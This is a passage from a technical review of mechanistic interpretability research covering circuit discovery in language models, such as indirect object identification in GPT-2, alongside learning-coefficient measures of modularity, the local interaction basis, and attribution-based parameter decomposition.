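Unlike the modules of a partition, circuits can share units. In the small perceptron from the section on clustering, $x_2$ feeds both hidden neurons, so it belongs to both the circuit for $y_1$, $\{x_1,x_2,h_1,y_1\}$, and the circuit for $y_2$, $\{x_2,h_2,y_2\}$. A partition would have to put $x_2$ in a single module. It would also have to assign a module to units that no studied task needs, which belong to no circuit.

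A circuit may also have strong connections to the rest of the network. Suppose a task varies $x_1$ but always has $x_2=1$. Replacing the signal from $x_2$ to $h_1$ with its value on another of the task's inputs changes nothing, so the search removes that edge from the circuit for $y_1$, however large its weight is. It does the same for any connection whose signal doesn't vary within the task. The search also doesn't limit how much the circuit sends to other parts of the network.

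### How the replacement changes the circuit

If we replace the signal from $x_2$ with zero instead, the input to $h_1$ falls by 0.5, and the edge may have to stay in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

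They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced components outside the circuit with their average activations, and with this method the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well over 100 per cent. Using activations from a single contrasting prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered it. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

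A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing by the full network's result. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average 188. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few individual scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average and still behave quite differently from the network on many prompts.

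The correct circuit can depend on how edges are removed, so a better search method may not settle which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so the algorithm was known. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the characters. The network needs this information, so setting the edge to zero breaks it. But the positions are the same for every input, so swapping in the signal from another input has no effect. Three search algorithms that swapped signals between inputs appeared to make mistakes when judged against the circuit that zeroing requires. All three were perfect once Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that swapping requires and made them all work on edges.

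Both circuits are correct, but for different questions. For IOI, zeroing is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name at all, and averaging is appropriate if it should include only what chooses between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify the replacement and the score, as well as the set of prompts, to define a best circuit. The same problem arises with neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an experiment in which zeroing and swapping the same neurons gave completely conflicting results.

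### One behaviour, many circuits

Fixing the method doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. The neurons of each one could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. Some of the 85 may be the same circuit with dispensable connections added, because the test didn't require circuits to be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one.

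The median number of explanations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found many circuits in GPT-2 for one task, indirect object identification (IOI). They trained a mask to keep as few edges as possible while the model still solved the task with all other edges set to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits chose the right name on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, while random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

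When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times without the penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. They take this small overlap as evidence against a common core, although we would expect no edges to appear in all 20 circuits if each search had picked its edges at random. The shared edges also matter for the task. When Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits until 11 edges remained, the model still chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time using only those edges.

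The task was also easy to pass. A circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and guessing scores 50 per cent. The wrong name appears twice in each prompt and the right name once, so a subnetwork could succeed by favouring the rarer name, without doing most of what GPT-2 does. Chen and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that stricter requirements make circuits more alike:

| Search method on IOI | Requirement or replacement | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Shared |
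|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mask | Rank the right name first | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Trained mask | Match the network's probabilities for all words | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC | Set other edges to zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | Swap in signals from contrasting prompts | 174 | 608 | 29% |

The trained-mask searches differed only in their random seeds, and the ACDC searches differed only in the order in which they tested attention heads. Even under the stricter conditions, fewer than a third of the edges appeared in every circuit.

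Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and must predict D. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

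Edges found only for one band also improved performance on the others, although the circuits for different bands looked specialised and those for rare words were larger. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests found a difference in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues had trained to use different components for two rules, so the tests can detect real specialisation. But they can't rule out specialisation among features inside a component.

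Researchers can easily miss this common mechanism if they test circuits too leniently. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selects any one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Better statistics can remove some of the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts, so the circuit changes when researchers draw another sample. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that keeps a component only if it appears often enough over 1,000 randomly reduced datasets. Repeated runs gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973, where 1 means identical. But a method can return the same circuit every time even when other circuits would work just as well.

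Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This is less helpful for defining modules, because two circuits that share almost no edges group the network's parts differently, and a single partition can't match both.

### Circuits for single prompts

Some of the disagreement about IOI seems to come from treating two tasks as one. In half of the usual prompt formats, the answer is the first name in the sentence, and in the other half it is the second. Miller and colleagues found that the original circuit scored consistently higher when the answer was the second name. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three edges that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. When they excluded these edges, circuits for both kinds of prompt together scored close to guessing, but they still found circuits that worked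 when they searched on one kind at a time.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method finds which earlier components caused an attention head to attend to a word, and along which directions in activation space. It then repeats this for the attention heads among those components. GPT-2's circuits fell into clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names, while a Pythia model's clusters depended more on the wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the same components often recurred but used different directions, so whether the circuits looked alike depended on whether the units being compared were components or directions.

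Attribution graphs also describe single prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP blocks with an approximation whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. Each node in the graph is an active feature, an input word or an output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

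$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ includes every path between the two, with attention and other nonlinear steps frozen at their values for that prompt. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 therefore adds 1 to the target's input. On another prompt, the same two features can have a different weight. Researchers then prune the graph. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why attention heads attend where they do.

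These graphs can't provide a partition by themselves, since each leaves out every feature that is inactive on its prompt, and the replacement model may not compute its answer the way the original does. Comparing many prompts can still reveal structure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that grouped examples without seeing task labels. In all three models tested, every group contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, the algorithm also separated IOI prompts with two people from those with three.

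### Parts that recur across tasks

If different tasks reuse the same parts, those parts might be modules. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task about the colours of objects in a larger version of GPT-2. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads and used largely the same process. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the heads that represent a task, such as naming capitals, were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples.

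But all tasks may also need some of the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10 per cent of units by importance as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units and once with the neurons inside MLP blocks, using two methods to score importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

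"Reuse" in the table below is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The "specificity gap" is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
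| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Attention heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's examples but are hardly specific to the task. In one Llama model, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and one of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Neurons are more specific to a task but recur less across its examples. Indirect object identification (IOI) was an exception, because ablating its neurons didn't affect accuracy. This makes sense if the task depends mainly on attention heads, since Li and Subramani's neuron circuits don't include heads.

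The scoring method also had a large effect. With heads and blocks as units, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Some groups of heads do seem specific to a task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a search that found seven heads for IOI, six of which were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Restoring their signals improved performance on IOI, but did not have a clearly larger effect on any of the other tasks than restoring random groups of the same size. However, one head in the study contributed to at least four tasks, so specificity was a matter of degree.

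### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Ordinary training may spread a task over more parts than the task needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most weights forced to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense transformers that were about as good at predicting text. Ablating the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

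This shows that a large, diffuse circuit in a dense network needn't reflect the difficulty of the task. But a small circuit isn't necessarily a module, because other tasks may use the same parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in these sparse networks have a clear role on a given set of inputs, but that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

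### Building modules from circuits

A simple example poses a problem for two possible views of how circuits relate to modules. The first defines modules as whatever remains stable across many circuits. The second takes the overlap between circuits as evidence that networks are too entangled to have modules.

A network could have three modules of ten units each. One module reads the prompt and sends a few signals to the other two, one that adds numbers and one that recalls capital cities. The circuit for addition contains the reading and adding modules, and the circuit for capitals contains the reading and recalling modules. A third of all the units are in both circuits, and ablating either circuit ruins both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero even though the network is modular by construction. A method that keeps only the shared units would find the reading module and miss the other two.

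Grouping units by which circuits they belong to would be better, because it recovers all three modules. We can then test the units unique to each task for a double dissociation. Li and Subramani ran a test like this on heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating such components damaged other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from, or more.

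Most of these tasks don't use separate attention heads and MLP blocks. This is weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use different ones. Neuron circuits for unrelated tasks overlap very little. But the neurons in a circuit also differ so much between examples of the same task that there is little stable structure from which to build a module.

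Redundancy makes stability harder to judge. Suppose the adding module has two identical copies of every neuron, either copy is enough, and a search for the smallest circuit keeps one of each pair at random. If the search is run 20 times, a given neuron has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. Almost certainly, none of these neurons will be common to all the circuits, although every circuit uses the adding module. Comparing lists of edges, as Chen and colleagues did, can therefore miss a module that is always in use. Testing whether circuits work in each other's place, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, is more informative.

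Even if we could identify every interchangeable part, the groups would depend on which tasks we included. If we included a task that used only half of the adding module, grouping units by their circuits would split that module in two.

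## Modules as independent freedom in the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues propose looking for modules by measuring how much a network's weights can change before its behaviour does. A circuit depends on the task that researchers choose, but this method doesn't require choosing a task. If the weights in one part can vary freely regardless of what happens to the weights in another, the two parts are good candidates for separate modules. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that modular networks have more of this freedom than other networks, and that training therefore favours them.

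### Counting the weights that matter

The argument starts with the behavioural loss, $L_B$, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of a network with weights θ and those of the original network, with weights θ*, over the $n$ training inputs. The training loss wouldn't work here, because two classifiers that make different mistakes can have the same training loss.

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region of weight space around θ* where the behavioural loss is below ε. The learning coefficient measures how fast this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller:

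$$\lambda_B(\epsilon)=\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon)=2\lambda_B(\epsilon)$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective parameter count. If a network has one weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2$, the loss is below ε when $w$ is between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. This region has volume $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so λ is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1. A second weight with no effect on the output multiplies the volume by a constant, so the count remains 1. If the loss is $w^4$, the count is 1/2, because small changes to the weight affect the loss much less.

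The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory lets ε go to zero, and its "local" learning coefficient is the limit near one solution. Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε finite to ignore differences small enough to be noise. In their example, where the loss is $c^2w^2+w^4$ with a small $c$, the count is 1 for ε far below $c^4$ and 1/2 for ε far above it. (They give the crossover as $c^{1/4}$, apparently a misprint.) They leave open how to choose ε, but suggest that it could match the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

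### Three sources of freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three properties of a network that lower its effective parameter count.

Activations can be linearly dependent. Suppose three neurons in a layer satisfy $h_3=h_1+h_2$ on every training input. Adding $t$ to a next-layer neuron's weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ and subtracting $t$ from its weight from $h_3$ then leaves that neuron's input unchanged. Every neuron in the next layer has this freedom, so this one dependency removes as many effective parameters as the next layer has neurons. Exact dependencies are rare, but with a finite ε, a direction counts as absent if the activations vary along it by less than about $\sqrt\epsilon$.

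Gradients can be linearly dependent too. If small changes to the inputs of two neurons affect the network's output only through their sum, we can add a small $t$ to a weight into one neuron and subtract $t$ from the weight into the other from the same source, without changing the output to first order. The loss is then flat to second order, but larger changes may still raise it, as with $w^4$ at $w = 0$, so not all of this apparent freedom is real.

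Finally, ReLU neurons can be synchronised, meaning that they fire on exactly the same training inputs. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are synchronised, we can add $t$ times the incoming weights of $h_1$ to those of $h_2$, for any positive $t$. The activation of $h_2$ becomes $h_2+th_1$, and the next layer can subtract the extra term. A block of $s$ synchronised neurons provides up to $s^2$ free directions, including the $s$ rescalings that every ReLU layer allows. Ten neurons with different firing patterns therefore provide 10 free directions, two synchronised blocks of five provide 50, and one block of ten provides 100. The total is lower if dependent activations already account for some of these directions.

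### Why separate modules should have more freedom

Free directions, along which the weights can move without raising the loss, can't always be combined. They can in a network with three weights and loss $w_1^2$. If $w_1$ is zero, the loss stays at zero for any values of $w_2$ and $w_3$, so the network has two degrees of freedom.

Now suppose it has two weights, both zero, and the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$. This happens, for example, if an input passes through both weights in turn, so that the output is $w_1w_2x$. Changing either weight alone has no effect, but changing both does. The points with zero loss form a cross, so in the limit of small ε there is one degree of freedom, not two. At finite ε, the number of degrees of freedom is between one and two. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the volume is $4\sqrt\epsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\ln(1/\epsilon))$, which gives an effective parameter count of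 0.82 at $\epsilon=10^{-4}$.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply this to a network made of two modules, each with its own inputs and outputs. They divide the weights into those inside module 1 ($\theta_1$), those inside module 2 ($\theta_2$) and those that connect the modules. While the connecting weights stay at zero, the loss is a sum,

$$L_B=L_1(\theta_1)+L_2(\theta_2),$$

so a change within one module can't affect which changes are free in the other. The degrees of freedom in the two modules simply add up.

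If module 2 reads one variable $v$ from module 1, some of this independence disappears. A change that preserves module 1's own outputs may alter $v$, and with it the output of module 2. Only changes that also preserve $v$ are guaranteed to be independent of what happens in module 2. To count these, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty to module 1's loss:

$$L_{1,C}(\theta_1)=L_1(\theta_1)+\frac1n\sum_x\big(v(\theta_1^*,x)-v(\theta_1,x)\big)^2$$

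Each additional variable that module 2 reads adds another penalty, so the total penalty depends on how many variables pass between modules, not on how many connections carry them. If $v$ feeds a hundred neurons in module 2, it still adds one penalty, whereas the normalised cut would count a hundred edges.

Connections also differ in strength. If $v$ reaches module 2 through a weight $w$, a change in $v$ raises the loss by roughly $w^2$ times the square of the change. To keep the loss below ε, $v$ must stay within about $\sqrt\epsilon/w$ of its original value. If ε is $10^{-4}$ and $v$ could otherwise move by up to 1 in either direction, a connection of strength 1 restricts $v$ to 1 per cent of its range, and one of strength 0.1 restricts it to 10 per cent. Two connections of strength 0.1 from independent variables leave 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of the variables' joint range,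 so together they remove as much freedom as the single connection of strength 1.

Because the remaining shares multiply, their logarithms add. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that every connection of strength 1 removes the same number of degrees of freedom, $\tilde\gamma$, and estimate that one of strength $w_i$ removes

$$\gamma_i=\left(1-\frac{2\log w_i}{\log\epsilon}\right)\tilde\gamma.$$

This is zero at $w_i=\sqrt\epsilon$, below which they treat the connection as absent. Their proposed metric is the sum of $\log(w_i/\sqrt\epsilon)$ over all connections between modules, and the best partition minimizes this sum.

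The choice of ε can change which of two networks counts as more modular. At $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, two connections of size 0.1 carry the same total penalty as one of size 1. At $10^{-8}$ their total penalty is 50 per cent larger than that of the single connection, and at $10^{-3}$ it is a third smaller.

The metric also doesn't quite follow from the definition of the effective parameter count. To obtain the logarithm, Bushnaq and colleagues let $w_i$ shrink as a power of ε, but the weights of a trained network are fixed. When ε is far below both squared strengths, the volume then shrinks as fast for a connection of strength 0.1 as for one of strength 1, so under the definition, two weak connections count twice as much as one strong one. The logarithm instead measures how much volume is left. That may be the better quantity, since the case for expecting modular networks depends on volume.

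### Whether training favours modular networks

A Bayesian learner that starts from a prior over weights ends up with most of its probability in large regions of low loss. Near a solution, the volume with loss below ε is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$. At $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, a solution with λ = 1 therefore has about a hundred times the volume of one with λ = 1.5, other things being equal. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for lower λ among solutions with equal loss "internal model selection". If modular networks have lower λ, the learner will tend to find them.

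Networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayes' rule, so the preference may be weaker in practice. The preference also concerns the training loss, whereas the effective parameter count uses the behavioural loss, whose coefficient is at least as high. A network could have a lot of freedom to change its weights without raising the training loss, but little freedom to change them without affecting its outputs.

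A more serious gap is that the argument counts freedom only while the connections between modules stay as they are. Suppose module 1 passes its input $x_1$ through weights $p$ and $q$ in turn, and module 2 multiplies its own, independent input $x_2$ by $s$. Module 2 also receives module 1's intermediate signal through a weight $r$. The outputs are

$$y_1=qp\,x_1,\qquad y_2=s\,x_2+rp\,x_1.$$

With $p$, $q$ and $s$ all equal to 1, the effective parameter counts at small ε are:

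| Connection | Counting only $p$, $q$ and $s$ | Counting $r$ as well |
|---|---|---|
| $r=0$ (separate modules) | 2 | 3 |
| $r=0.5$ (joined modules) | 3 | 3 |

Doubling $p$ and halving $q$ changes nothing if the modules are separate, but doubles the signal to module 2 if they are joined. The joined network therefore loses that freedom, as the argument predicts, but halving $r$ as well restores it. In the separate network, $r$ has to stay at zero, which is as much a constraint as having to stay at 0.5. Once we count every weight, the modular network has no more freedom than the joined one.

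Some changes in a shared variable can't be undone this way, so the example doesn't refute the argument. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say they can't confidently conclude that networks with more separate modules have lower counts overall. They claim only that modularity lowers the count, all else being equal, and they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have some other advantage.

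One possible reason is reuse. A network that has to add two pairs of numbers needs fewer effective parameters if it uses one adder for both than if it builds two. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks on this task, the networks learned two separate adders, so training doesn't always find the solution with fewer effective parameters. But the example shows that separating functions can conflict with saving parameters.

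The count also depends on the training data, because the behavioural loss only compares outputs on training inputs. Two neurons that are synchronised on those inputs may fire separately on others, so much of the freedom can disappear when all possible inputs are considered. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, there are some choices of weights for which reordering and rescaling neurons are the only changes that preserve the network's function. In their experiments on untrained networks, additional freedom became more common with depth and less common with width. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves a related result for all deep ReLU architectures with at least two neurons per layer.

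Bushnaq and colleagues have a partial answer for dependent activations. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes the weights that read unused directions towards zero. The network will then largely ignore those directions on new inputs too. Bushnaq and colleagues make no such argument for synchronised neurons.

### The interaction basis

The metric needs a graph whose nodes don't change whenever the weights do. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe each layer with new coordinates, the interaction basis, which removes the freedom due to dependent activations and dependent gradients. If $f$ is the list of a layer's activations and $y_k$ are the network's outputs, the method uses two matrices:

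$$G=\frac1n\sum_x ff^\top,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f}\right)\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f}\right)^{\!\top}$$

$G$ records how the activations vary together, and $M$ records how the outputs respond to them. The method has two steps:

1. Rotate the activations to make $G$ diagonal, drop the directions in which they are always zero, and rescale the others so that their average square is 1.
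2. Rotate again to make $M$ diagonal, drop the directions that don't affect the outputs, and rescale the rest according to how much they do.

This solves two problems with the normalised cut. Rescaling a neuron makes no difference, because the first step undoes it. If we replace a neuron with two copies and halve their outgoing weights, the copies become a single direction again. More generally, the result is the same after any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates, except that axes may be reversed and directions that affect the outputs equally can be chosen in more than one way.

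The interaction basis does not remove the freedom due to synchronised neurons. Its derivation also assumes that activations and gradients vary independently of each other, and that the free directions mostly stay within single layers. Bushnaq and colleagues call these strong assumptions.

### What the experiments found

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that uses gradients with respect to the next layer instead of the final output. This version takes less computation and gave similar results. Each direction in the new coordinates is a node, or "feature". They calculate the strength of an edge between features in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by its average effect on the later one as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. They then take the root mean square over the dataset,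 so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues put the logarithms of the edge strengths into Newman's Q and searched for the best partition. Their formula includes an expected strength only for pairs of features in adjacent layers, so it doesn't penalise modules for missing connections within a layer. But Q is a sum over edges, and the theory uses a count of variables. They wanted to calculate how many nodes must be removed to disconnect two modules, but this required too much computation. They describe the analysis as a first proof of concept.

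The clearest test was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Networks usually solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Calculations with different frequencies should hardly interact, so each frequency should form a module. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such networks. In the one they chose as their simplest example, the modules the method found mostly matched the three main frequencies, after the researchers adjusted a setting that controls module size. The modules in the other four networks were less clear-cut, and the researchers concluded that the method doesn't find modules reliably.

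Bushnaq and colleagues had more success with small perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although the hidden layers had 60 neurons each. For all five networks, the new coordinates needed fewer edges than principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. In each layer, the network also distinguished animals from vehicles mostly through a single direction. When they set this direction to its average value for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. Some increase is unsurprising, since this gives the network part of the answer, but the increase shows that the network uses the direction.

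They found no evidence of modules in two language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M. In GPT-2, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, but principal components did almost as well. The first four directions mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and the others were hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which produced both papers, calls the outcome "mostly a negative result" in its summary of them, *The Local Interaction Basis*.

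This is weak evidence that language models lack modules, because the method didn't reliably find the expected modules even in the addition networks. It doesn't refute the argument about freedom either, since the failure could come from the coordinates, the edges or the search. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the coordinates. A linear change of coordinates can't produce more features than a layer has dimensions, but language models may represent many more by using only a few at a time. An alternative is to look for directions in the space of weights, as *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) does.

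### Learning coefficients of individual parts

Nobody can compute the learning coefficient of a large network exactly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds even for small architectures. Researchers therefore estimate it, using a method from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They sample many sets of weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the training loss $\ell_n$ rises on average:

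$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied this to single attention heads by varying one head's weights and freezing the rest. They tracked each head in a two-layer transformer through training and grouped heads whose estimates rose and fell similarly. The groups matched the heads' functions. For example, "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences, fell into a different group from heads that memorise common combinations of words.

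The estimates also depended on the data. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on the training text, but one had a much higher value than the other on computer code. Ablating that head mostly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with that head specialising in code. Wang and colleagues caution that they can't check the estimates against true values in a transformer, and they trust the ranking of the heads more than the values themselves.

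A related method measures how each head responds when certain patterns become slightly more common in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports that these responses separated known groups of heads in a transformer with three million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares the method to how biologists identify gene modules, by finding genes whose activity rises and falls together. Like other measures of joint activity, the method could group parts that respond to the same data without communicating, such as the tracks for ducks and shadows.

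These experiments show that learning coefficients are informative about what a part does, but they don't show whether modular networks have lower ones. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024) offers some indirect evidence. Its modular recurrent networks withstood random changes to their connections better than non-modular networks with as many trainable parameters, as expected if they had more freedom. But they were more sensitive to changes in the trained parameters that control how quickly each neuron responds. In *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, Li proposes using learning coefficients to quantify modularity and comparing the results with those of clustering and mutual information.

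A more direct test would compare the joint effective parameter count of two parts with the sum of their separate counts, each measured with the other part frozen. The two numbers should be equal if the parts don't interact. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ with both weights at zero, each weight has a count of 0 alone, but their joint count is 1. For an output of $w_1w_2x$ with both weights at 1, each weight has a count of 1 alone, and their joint count is still 1 because a change in one can offset a change in the other. A difference in either direction would therefore show an interaction, but two parts that interact in both ways could still appear independent if the differences cancelled out.

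## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition avoids the interaction basis's limit on the number of features by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. It treats all of a network's weights as one list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. If a weight is 0.5, one component might contribute 0.7 to it and another −0.2. Components can therefore share neurons, and a single component can have non-zero entries in several layers.

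Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The relevant neurons may lie in several layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in weight space implements the fact. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the direction should make no difference on any other input. They call such components the network's mechanisms.

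### Three requirements

The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them for any one input, and each should be simple. APD turns these requirements into three losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

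The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components $P_c$. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on input $x$. It adds up only the $k$ components that contribute most, runs the network with the resulting weights $\kappa(x)$, and measures the difference $D$ between the two outputs. (In practice $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs.)

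In the simplicity loss, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components that APD kept and 0 for the others. Each $\lambda$ is a singular value of a component's matrix in layer $l$, the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its main directions. The matrix's rank is the number of non-zero singular values. With $p$ between 0 and 1, the sum is a smooth substitute for the rank.

All three requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues want the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input, averaged over the training data. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could count as one component, and no input would need more than one. Without the minimality loss, each weight could be its own component. Without the faithfulness loss, the components could reproduce the network's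 outputs by a different computation.

Their simplest test case shows how this works. A small network receives 40 inputs, most of them zero at any time, squeezes them through a layer of 10 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ matters only when its input is non-zero. If three inputs are non-zero, describing $W$ by columns takes three rank-1 matrices, while describing it as one component always takes a rank-10 matrix, so the description by columns is shorter. But if the training data usually had twenty non-zero inputs, the single-component description would be shorter. The best decomposition of the same weights therefore depends on the input distribution.

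### Toy networks with known mechanisms

APD recovered the 40 columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, could have found at most 10. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6 per cent too short.

Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, so that several functions had to share each neuron. APD found a component for each function. To test the components, Braun and colleagues repeatedly ablated half of them. The output hardly changed when they spared the components for the non-zero inputs, and changed a lot when they didn't. But some components partly served a second function, and this was more common in a network whose 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

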